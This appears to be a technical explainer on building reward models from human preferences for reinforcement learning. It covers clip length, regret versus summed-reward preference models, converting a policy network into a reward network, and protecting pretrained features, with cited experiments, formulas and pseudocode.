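Suppose a run has three steps, two along the path and one through the exit. One reward model gives the steps rewards of (0, 0, 3), and another gives them (1, 1, 1). Both sums are 3, so both models predict with probability 0.82 that the designer will prefer this run to one with a sum of 1.5. Comparing the complete run with a second run cannot show which model is better if both models give the second run the same total.

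The loss depends on the sum of the step rewards, so every step reward in the chosen run receives the same gradient. If the network could adjust each step separately, training would spread the reward evenly across them. The network learns to score steps differently only when similar steps appear in other runs with different outcomes.

The two models can train different agents. Under (1, 1, 1), a character that paces up and down the path might collect a point per step for as long as the game lasts, while under (0, 0, 3) pacing earns nothing. The evenly spread reward is safe if the network also subtracts a point for each step back, because pacing then adds up to zero. But if the designer saw only clean runs to the exit, her choices don't teach the network to do this. The two models can also differ when the algorithm discounts later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the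 run is worth 2.71 under (1, 1, 1) and 2.43 under (0, 0, 3).

Raters may also discount rewards, but earlier ones instead of later ones. One of Lee and colleagues' simulated raters multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip, like a person who remembers the ending best. This rater values the run at 3 if its rewards are (0, 0, 3) and at 2.71 if they are (1, 1, 1), so a reward model that assumes a plain sum will get some of the rater's choices wrong.

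Shorter clips reduce the ambiguity. If the designer compares single steps, the first model predicts that she will prefer the exit step to a path step 95% of the time, while the second predicts half the time. Another approach is to collect the reasons for each choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons do not uniquely identify the per-step reward, and has raters record their reasons along with their preferences. The reward model learns to predict both, and the reasons provide more information about what mattered in the clip.

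That method compares clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. When starting points differ, the designer's choice can reflect a better position instead of better play. Suppose one clip begins a step from the left exit and shows the character going through it, while another begins on the far shore and shows two seconds of excellent running. If the designer picks the first clip, a summed model gives its steps more reward, even though the character may have played better in the second. Giving both runs the same start removes this problem. The comparisons then cannot measure how much better one starting point is than another, but this does little harm with whole-run scores, because the policy cannot choose where it starts.

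Summed scores have a different problem when episodes vary in length. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the difference between their sums unchanged, so comparisons of equal-length clips fit the reward equally well with or without the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that the constant can still reverse the goal. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy exits as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes every step worth +1, and the best policy never leaves.

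Whole-run scores avoid this problem because adding a constant to every run's score doesn't change their ranking. One remedy for summed scores is to pad clips that end early with steps whose reward is fixed at zero. Adding a constant then changes the reward of the real steps but not the padding, so it can affect comparisons between clips. Without this padding, Knox and colleagues found that summed models performed catastrophically in grid worlds where runs could end at different times.

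Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, explaining that ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals part of the task. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant partly explains why fixed lengths became common.

### Short clips in robots and Atari games

Most work with summed scores follows the experiments of Christiano and colleagues in 2017. In eight simulated robot tasks, people compared clips of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. With 700 human comparisons per task, on most tasks the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the simulator's true reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as answers computed from the true reward, except on a four-legged robot, where they were better. However, each result with human answers came from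 a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two tasks.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons of 1.7-second clips learned something on most games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, which the researchers suggest is because short clips of this game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent driving at random seldom passes another car, so the score gave it little to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards passing one.

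None of these reward models used the policy's weights, and the policy was a separate network with its own design. For the robots, the reward network had two layers of 64 units. For Atari, it had four small convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, followed by a layer of 64 units and a scalar output. These experiments show that a reward model can work without starting from a policy, but they didn't test whether starting from one would have helped.

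The researchers also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using computer-generated answers. When they cut the robot clips to a single step, performance differed greatly, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond that, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, which balanced the ambiguity of long clips against the time people spend working out what they are looking at.

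Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training also worked poorly, and produced the endless Pong rallies. In the full method, a quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as the policy improved. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that those about new behaviour carried enough weight. This test is good evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training. It doesn't show whether the starting network matters, because both versions used the same kind of reward model.

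More recently, in *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also found in a small test that clips of medium length gave better results than very short or very long ones. They train a policy directly from clip comparisons, without a reward model. They ask several raters about each pair and convert the share who prefer one clip into a score difference, so 82% becomes 1.5. In their model, raters also estimate what will happen after the clip. Errors in that estimate matter less when the clip is longer, because the events after it are further in the future. But the method also multiplies together a ratio of action probabilities for every step, and this product becomes erratic over long clips.

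### Marking progress within one run

Short clips are less useful when tasks take minutes and differ from run to run. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team faced this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their agents acted in a simulated house, where a human player gave instructions or asked questions for five minutes. Two episodes could have different rooms, conversations and tasks, which made them hard to compare. Starting both from identical conditions would not have helped much, because long interactions soon diverge.

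The team instead asked raters to watch one recorded episode and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark. Picking up another object or wandering into a different room earned a negative one. Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

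The team calls its method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, because each comparison is between two times. For moments $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_2$ the later, let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the utilities of the run up to each. The loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all marks between them are positive} \\ -\log \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all marks between them are negative} \\ C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them} \end{cases}$$

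where $C$ is a constant weight. Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. (The main text of the paper prints a different formula, which has no minimum. This version follows the pseudocode in its appendix.)

The first two cases are the ordinary logistic loss. The third case keeps the utility flat when nothing noteworthy happens. Without it, the utility could drift between marks, and the agent would earn or lose reward for uneventful steps.

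During reinforcement learning, the agent received $U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$ at each step. These rewards add up to the total change in utility, so picking up the duck and dropping it again brings no net gain if the utility returns to where it was. The team also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward 17 steps away counted for about half. The agent therefore does best by reaching a high utility early and staying there.

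The agent practised on recorded instructions while continuing to imitate human players. The team initialised the reward model from an imitation-trained agent. They also trained it to imitate human players and to learn from artificial mistakes, such as an episode paired with the wrong instruction.

In five-minute sessions, live human partners judged the agent successful in 89% of interactions. The paper reports this as both 92% and 93% of the success rate of humans in the same role. The agent did significantly better than one trained only by imitation, and finished its tasks sooner. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tests did well on those tests but struggled with human partners.

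The team also repeated the process for one task, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent and another 66,000 with the agent that the first round produced. Each round improved the agent, and after the second, it scored higher than humans.

These results are strong evidence that marks can train a useful reward. They do not show that marks work better than ordinary comparisons of two episodes, because the team did not train an agent on such comparisons. In the closest test, the team trained a reward model to predict the marks themselves and used its predictions as rewards of 1, −1 or 0. An agent trained on these rewards beat pure imitation but did clearly worse than the agent trained on changes in utility. The team describes this experiment as preliminary.

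Marks may also favour short-sighted behaviour. Raters find it easier to judge what has just happened than its distant consequences, and the loss weights every mark equally. If raters usually mark knocking things over as a mistake, an agent may avoid tipping out a box even when the object it needs is at the bottom. Judging longer stretches of behaviour would help, but would also give the agent fewer rewards to learn from.

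### Results or decisions

When we score a trajectory by summing its rewards, we assume that people choose the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge how good the decisions were instead. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, but ends just before the crash. Another begins with a car about to crash, and the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher sum of rewards. Most people would presumably still prefer the driving in the second.

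The paper proposes regret as the score, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward under the best possible play from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s, a)$ the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then plays as well as possible. Then

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\right)$$

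In a maze where the agent loses one point per step, two steps towards the exit and two steps away from it both add up to −2. The steps towards the exit have zero regret because they are optimal. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the clip with steps towards the exit, while the summed-reward model predicts an even split.

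Luck also affects preferences differently when trajectories are scored by regret. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it earns nothing. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize were 9 points, it would lose half a point on average, and declining would be better. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from the ranking whether to gamble. A rater who judges the decision by its regret prefers gambling in the first case and declining in the second. This advantage matters most when raters always make the same choice between the same options. When their choices vary, the frequency of each choice also carries information about the size of the rewards under the Bradley-Terry model.

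To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants to run a delivery van on a grid. Each move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Fifty participants gave 1,812 usable judgements. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave.

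The researchers then fitted reward functions to the answers and computed the best policy for each. With at least about 180 judgements, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With between 18 and 90 judgements, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. Without the clip pairs that the researchers had selected to help the summed model, that model's policies were worse than acting at random.

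This evidence shows that people consider more than the reward inside a clip, but it is weaker evidence that they consider regret in particular. The delivery game was deterministic, so regret equals $V^*(\text{start}) - (\text{sum of the clip's rewards} + V^*(\text{end}))$. A rater who considers only how much better or worse off the van ended up would therefore give the same answers as one who judges each decision. The participants had also learned exactly what everything in the game was worth, unlike people who judge robots or essays.

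### Replies to the regret objection

In a 2023 paper, the same group studied what happens when people judge by regret but engineers fit a summed score anyway. The network then learns each action's advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. An agent that treats the advantage as its reward still learns the best policy, and often learns it faster because a mistake lowers its reward immediately. This could explain why summed scores have worked so well in practice.

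The argument holds only if the best action's fitted reward is zero everywhere, and comparisons of equal-length clips do not guarantee that. If some loop of actions has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever, while if every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode. Knox and colleagues simulated 1,080 training runs in 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that used the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest fitted advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Padding clips after the episode ended moved the best action's reward closer to zero. All the preferences in these tests were generated from the regret formula, so the results assume that people judge by regret and do not test whether that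 is true.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that scoring trajectories by regret assumes raters know how the world works. In its example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and a rater wrongly believes that moving off the left edge brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A regret-based reward model is fitted as if the rater knew the true layout, so it assigns a high reward to the left edge itself.

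They propose adding the rater's expectation to the sum of rewards:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is how much future reward the rater expects from the final situation, whether or not the rater is right. Training fits $r$ and $V$ together and then keeps only $r$, so the mistaken belief is discarded with $V$. The formula also works for clips of unequal length. If people judge by summed reward alone, the fitted $V$ can be zero everywhere, and the formula reduces to the summed-reward model. But that simpler model can learn the wrong reward from people who also consider future reward.

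Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 20 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a robot task. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the two values of $V$ cancelled. The simulated raters chose between clips using the formula that the method assumes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, but replaces the rater's possibly mistaken expectation with $V^*$.

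Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 robot experiments as evidence that people look ahead, but the Enduro result is better evidence, because human raters there rewarded progress towards passing a car. The robot agents were trained on 1,400 computer-generated answers, which depended only on the reward inside each clip, when Christiano and colleagues observed that the fitted rewards seemed to favour behaviour that usually came before high reward.

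Assmus and colleagues also add expected future reward to the sum, but assume that raters predict how the policy they are watching will continue. Predicting this seems easier than imagining perfect play. A designer who watches the character run towards the left exit can guess it will probably get there, even if she doesn't know the fastest route.

Engineers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to make people's choices fit a chosen model. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret brought their choices close to the chosen model, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training participants to apply either model also worked, but for one of the models the training failed to carry over to a new task, possibly because the session was too tiring.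 Rewording the question took the least effort, but its effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This instruction matches the summed score. It may have made the raters follow the summed model more closely than they would have without it, although nobody tested this.

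Comparing complete runs avoids much of the dispute. If two runs begin in the same situation, continue to the end and involve no chance events, the one with the higher sum of rewards also has the lower regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore compares whole trajectories, even though this makes it harder for the reward model to learn which steps mattered. In the island game, the designer can compare complete runs because each takes only ten seconds.

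Language models usually fall into this category too, since raters compare complete responses to the same prompt. The preference models differ again in a conversation, where a response that asks a useful question may help only several turns later. Standard training treats each response as if nothing followed it. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes sense if people judge by regret, because their choice between two responses already accounts for the effect on later turns. If people judge only the response itself, the language model never learns to ask the question.

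The same issue arises when people judge part of a chain of reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people evaluate an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue. They may prefer one partial solution to another even though neither has yet produced an answer that could be rewarded. A reward model for such steps has to predict how the solution will turn out, much as the value function does when the only reward comes at the end.

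## Turning a policy network into a reward network

Engineers can make a reward model by copying the policy and replacing its action head with a scalar head. The copied weights come from imitation learning or text prediction, so only the new layers start from random values.

### The steps of the conversion

For the island game, the conversion has seven steps.

1. Engineers copy the fine-tuned policy. They keep the original, because reinforcement learning will start from it.
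2. They remove the copy's action head. The remaining backbone outputs a list of features for each time step.
3. They choose which features the score will depend on, such as those at the last step or those at every step.
4. They attach a scalar head with random weights. The scores mean nothing yet.
5. They choose which weights to train. With a frozen backbone, only the scalar head changes. In full training, the backbone changes too.
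6. They fit the trainable weights to the designer's comparisons by lowering the Bradley-Terry loss.
7. They normalise the scores, for example by subtracting the average score of some reference runs.

In pseudocode, the usual version for a language model looks like this:

```
backbone    = copy(policy.backbone)        # leave out the action head
scalar_head = random_linear(n_features, 1)

score(run):
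    features = backbone(run)               # one list per token
    return scalar_head(features[last])

trainable = scalar_head + backbone         # or scalar_head alone
for chosen, rejected in comparisons:
    loss = -log(sigmoid(score(chosen) - score(rejected)))
    adjust trainable weights to lower loss

offset = average of score(run) over reference runs
reward(run) = score(run) - offset
```

The new head can be very small. Ziegler and colleagues used a language model with 774 million weights and 1,280 features. Its action head needed 1,280 weights for each of 50,257 tokens, while a linear scalar head needs only 1,280 weights in total, plus at most one constant.

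### Which features the score depends on

A language model computes the features at each token from that token and the ones before it, so only the features at the last token can reflect the whole response. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, and took each summary's score from the end-of-text token.

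The scalar head also outputs a number at every earlier token. In one example, the output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. Outputs before the end marker were almost always negative, for both good and bad summaries. The loss depends only on the output at the end marker, so the earlier outputs are not a running judgement of the summary.

Engineers have to find that marker correctly. Texts in a batch differ in length, so software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and takes the token before it. If the end marker also served as padding, the code would pick the last word instead. Huang and colleagues advise against using one token for both purposes because training usually ignores padding, and the policy would then not learn to end its summaries.

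The last position is less useful in the video game. Jelley and colleagues' policy processes 32 images at a time, or about three seconds of play, so its features at the end of a ten-second run contain nothing about the first several seconds. Their reward model therefore uses the features from every step. The agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a recurrent memory that carries information through the episode. At any moment, its scalar head can output a utility for the run so far.

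### The video-game network in numbers

The game policy has about 103 million weights. A convolutional network turns each image into 1,024 numbers, and an eight-layer transformer combines these across the 32 most recent steps. The transformer outputs 1,024 features per step, and the action head turns these into probabilities for 12 buttons and two joysticks.

To build the reward model, Jelley and colleagues kept the policy network up to those features. They padded every run to 100 steps with black images, which gives 102,400 features per run. A small network then reduces the 1,024 features at each step to three numbers. A second network takes the resulting 300 numbers and outputs one score.

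| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights, including constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, same weights at every step | 1,024 | 256 | 262,400 |
| Second layer, same weights at every step | 256 | 3 | 771 |
| Third layer, on all steps joined together | 300 | 256 | 77,056 |
| Last layer | 256 | 1 | 257 |
| Total | | | 340,484 |

Reducing each step to three numbers keeps the head small. If the third layer had taken all 102,400 features directly, it would have needed about 26 million weights.

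Joining the steps also preserves their order, so the score for the whole run can depend on when something happened. The black images indicate when the run ended, which is useful because the preferences in the experiment favoured shorter runs among those that reached the same kind of destination.

Training changed only these roughly 340,000 weights, about a third of one percent of the policy's size, and left the backbone frozen. Jelley and colleagues say they initialise the reward model from the agent, following the procedure for language models, but more precisely they reuse the policy's features. Their experiment can show whether those features help predict preferences, but not whether the policy's weights are a good starting point for training a whole network.

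Freezing the backbone lets engineers compute the features once and store them. A thousand runs produce about 102 million numbers, which fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory. Many passes through the data then take little compute. For most sizes of training set, the game reward model was trained for 200 passes, with an L2 penalty.

However, the head can only use information in the backbone's features. Suppose the designer prefers runs that don't trample the flowerbeds. If human players ignored the flowers, a network could predict their actions well without any feature for flowers, and training the head would not add one. A preference between exits is less likely to cause this problem, because a policy that steers to an exit needs features for where it is going.

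After training, Jelley and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest score among the training runs became 0 and the highest became 1. If the raw scores ranged from −4 to 6, a raw score of 3 would become 0.7. They call this step crucial and often overlooked. Their reinforcement learning algorithm multiplies each update by the run's score, so the range of the scores affects the size of the updates and how much they vary. A new run scores below 0 or above 1 if its raw score is outside the range of the training runs.

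### The language-model recipe

Language-model developers usually retrain the backbone as well. Ziegler and colleagues added a randomly initialized linear layer to their starting language model and trained the whole network on human choices. When they collected comparisons during reinforcement learning, they fitted the reward model 20 times. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new random layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. This kept the weights from carrying over errors from an earlier reward model.

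In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a later OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained language models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then initialised both the policy and the reward model from this supervised model, again giving the reward model a random linear head. The reward model therefore started with features that already supported writing summaries, while Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation reward model started with features from general text prediction.

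The head's random weights came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Huang and colleagues give its standard deviation as $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and regard the $1/(d+1)$ printed in the original paper as a typo. The two agree if the printed value is a variance.

This initialization keeps the first scores at a reasonable scale. With 4,096 features, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If each feature has a variance of about 1, the score is a sum of 4,096 terms, each with a variance of about 1/4,097, so its variance is about 1. With much larger weights, the model would start training with confident but random predictions, and the first updates would mostly undo them.

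The head's random starting weights can still affect the result. OpenAI's team trained its summarisation reward models with three to ten random seeds and kept the best one, because both these weights and the order of the comparisons made a difference.

The two projects also set the zero point of their scores differently. Ziegler and colleagues' scores average zero on text from the original language model, while Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. With the second method, a positive score suggests that a summary is better than a typical human one, though only loosely across different posts.

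The scale of the learned score matters when engineers combine it with a reward they set by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to text that lacked a sentence or line ending in the required place. Their normalised scores had a standard deviation of 1, so this matched the score of a text one standard deviation below average. With a reward model whose scores ranged from −30 to 3, the same −1 would have been a high reward.

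### The reward model and the value network

The value function, which predicts future reward, is often a second network with a scalar head. It can have the same layers as the reward model, but the two learn from different data.

Suppose the character has just turned onto the left path, and the reward model scores a successful run at 2.0. If the current policy reaches the exit from there half the time and otherwise earns nothing, the correct value is 1.0. If more training raises the success rate to 90%, the correct value rises to 1.8. The score for a successful run stays at 2.0 because the designer's preferences haven't changed.

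The reward model learns from human comparisons and usually stays fixed while the policy trains. The value network learns from the rewards the policy earns, including any KL penalty, and has to keep changing as the policy improves. An inaccurate value network makes learning slower or less stable, whereas an inaccurate reward model changes what the policy learns to do.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value network with the reward model's weights. Its initial predictions are reasonable at the end of a summary, where the value and the score are nearly equal, but may be poor for earlier tokens. In Huang and colleagues' example, a value network initialized this way would predict −4.87 after the first token of a summary whose final score was 0.65. Training the value network corrects such predictions.

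The value network was also separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network could have partly destroyed the pretrained policy early in training. DeepMind's agent instead fed its value head the same features as its action heads, and still improved.

### Why the reward model is a separate copy

One network with an action head and a scalar head would need fewer weights than two separate networks. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reward model and a value network of the same size, and the KL penalty required a fourth network, the original supervised model. At 6.7 billion weights each, the four networks total about 27 billion.

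Ziegler and colleagues hoped that sharing would also make the reward model better. Reinforcement learning would keep improving the shared features, so the reward model might stay strong enough that the policy could not exploit its mistakes.

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train the policy and a scalar reward head on shared weights, but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes. Giving the reward head one labelled example for every policy episode would take about 33 passes through the labels. They trained their separate reward model for only one pass, because more passes risked overfitting. With fewer passes, the policy's updates would dominate the shared weights and the reward scores would get worse. They give the same reason for starting the reward model from the original language model instead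 of the current policy.

A shared backbone also makes the reward unstable. Every update to the policy changes the features, which changes the scores of runs that the designer has already compared. The policy could then get a higher score without behaving better.

This argument does not apply when the backbone is frozen. In the video game, reinforcement learning trained only the policy's action head, so the policy and the reward model had identical backbones throughout and could in principle have shared one copy.

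The failure also involved one particular combination, a reward model that shared weights with a policy during reinforcement learning. A reward model can keep an action head and continue imitating a fixed dataset without taking in millions of new episodes. Two of the methods below do this to protect the backbone's features.

### How a new head can damage good features

In full training, the updates to the backbone pass through the scalar head. If $h$ stands for the features, $w$ for the head's weights and $d$ for the chosen run's score minus the rejected run's, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the chosen run's features is

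$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1 - \sigma(d))\,w$$

Training starts with a random $w$, so the backbone changes to suit a random head while the head is still learning to use the backbone. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for networks that predict a number or classify images.

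A network with a single feature can illustrate the mechanism. Let $x_1$ be the character's progress along the path and $x_2$ its progress along the top of a wall. The feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the score is this feature times a head weight $v$. Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The designer values both kinds of progress equally, so the correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. But every run in the training data stays on the path, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a correct score of 1.

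If the backbone is frozen, training moves $v$ to 1. The network then scores both path runs and wall runs correctly, even though the training data contained no wall runs.

Now suppose that $v$ starts at 0 and everything trains together, in small steps that reduce the squared error. The updates are

$$\frac{dv}{dt} \propto (1 - vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} \propto (1 - vb_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

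The last one is zero because no training run includes any progress along the wall. The first two keep $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value of 1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, which happens at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The network scores path runs perfectly, but gives an equally good wall run only 0.79. Training should have made the whole change in the head, but it made part of it in the feature, and only for the kind of run that appeared in training.

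Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks with squared error. When the pretrained features are good and some test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, training the full network from a random or zero head produces errors on those inputs. Stopping early doesn't help, because the error on them is never low during training.

They then tested real image classifiers on ten pairs of data sets. In one pair, a network trained on sketches had to recognise the same objects in photographs, clip art and paintings. The average accuracies were as follows.

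| What was trained | Images like the training data (%) | Unfamiliar images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head and backbone together | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then both | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head gave better results than full training on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets. The two exceptions closely resembled the training data. With weaker pretrained features, full training could also do better on unfamiliar images, since changing those features did less harm.

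The measurements fit the theory only in part. On a test with animal pictures, full training moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the first number is larger, but in the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data would not have moved at all. Training the head first had a much clearer effect, reducing both movements by a factor of nearly 20.

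### Ways to protect the features

The simplest remedy is to train the scalar head on a frozen backbone first, then unfreeze the backbone and continue training. By then, the head already makes good predictions, so the errors that drive the backbone's updates are smaller. In the one-feature example, $v$ would already equal 1 and nothing else would change. This adds little training time because the head trains quickly. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not reward models, where noisy labels and a different loss could change the size of the benefit.

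Another remedy is to keep the language model's action head and train it alongside the scalar head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, use the loss

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\right)$$

where $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the action head gives to the chosen response $y_c$ after the prompt $x$. The second term makes the chosen response more probable, so the features must remain useful for generating text. In most of the experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. For a response with a log-probability of −100, the text loss is almost exactly 10, or a tenth of the ordinary imitation loss. The added term is therefore a weak form of imitation learning.

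Two other versions compared the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but imitating the chosen response was simpler and gave the most stable results.

In the main experiments, Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, was trained on up to 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. The first test uses new pairs from the same collection. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench have different prompts and responses. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

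| Comparisons | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Trained with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Trained with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
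| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Trained with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Yang and colleagues cite the results with 8,000 comparisons as evidence that training distorts the features of reward models too. The evidence is limited. The frozen model scored 3.7 points higher on HHH-Alignment, but the two models were practically equal on MT-Bench. The models also differed in their heads, which were non-linear for the frozen model and linear for the ordinary trained model.

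The trained model did better on all three tests with more data. The frozen model hardly improved between 8,000 and 400,000 comparisons, which suggests that it was limited by its features rather than the number of labels. So a frozen backbone may be enough to recognise which exit a character reached, but not to judge answers to a wide range of questions.

The case for the text loss is stronger, because it improved accuracy on every test and at every training set size, with the largest gains on HHH-Alignment. It may help by preserving the features. But accuracy also rose on familiar data, by 2.9 points with 8,000 comparisons, so the text loss probably reduces overfitting more generally. It also trains the backbone on every word of the chosen responses, while a comparison provides only one label for two whole texts.

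With 400,000 comparisons, averaging three ordinary reward models scored 73.7 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 73.4 in the table, but it scored three points lower on HHH-Alignment and required training three models. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model whose head was trained first, so it doesn't show whether that remedy, which takes less compute, would have worked as well.

In these experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the backbone with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. This limits how much the features can change. They also trained all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the text loss. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for another group's reward model that used the same language model and data. Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, and the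 score on ordinary chat fell slightly.

DeepMind had used a similar idea for its agents in the simulated house. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model starts from the imitation-trained agent, keeps its action heads and gains a scalar head for the utility. It trains on three equally weighted losses. The first is the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry loss on the raters' marks. The second is an imitation loss on recordings of two people playing together, so the backbone must keep features that predict human actions. The third trains the network to classify whether an image and a piece of language come from the same episode.

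About a third of the training episodes also contained an artificial mistake. The software either swapped in an instruction from another episode or replaced something the agent had said. These examples helped the reward model learn that an agent deserves no credit for fetching a duck if the instruction was to count the chairs.

After collecting a second round of tower-building data, the team again started both the reward model and the agent from the original imitation-trained agent, much as Ziegler and colleagues went back to the original language model for each new fit. The paper reports that the two added losses helped the reward model, but gives no figures. Because the system combined the starting weights, the added losses and the artificial mistakes, the agent's success doesn't show how much each contributed.

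## Reading the reward from the policy's own action probabilities

Engineers can also keep the policy's action head and compute a reward from the probabilities it gives to the actions in a run. A network used this way is an implicit reward model, while one with a scalar head is an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the implicit reward for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

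### From the best policy back to the reward

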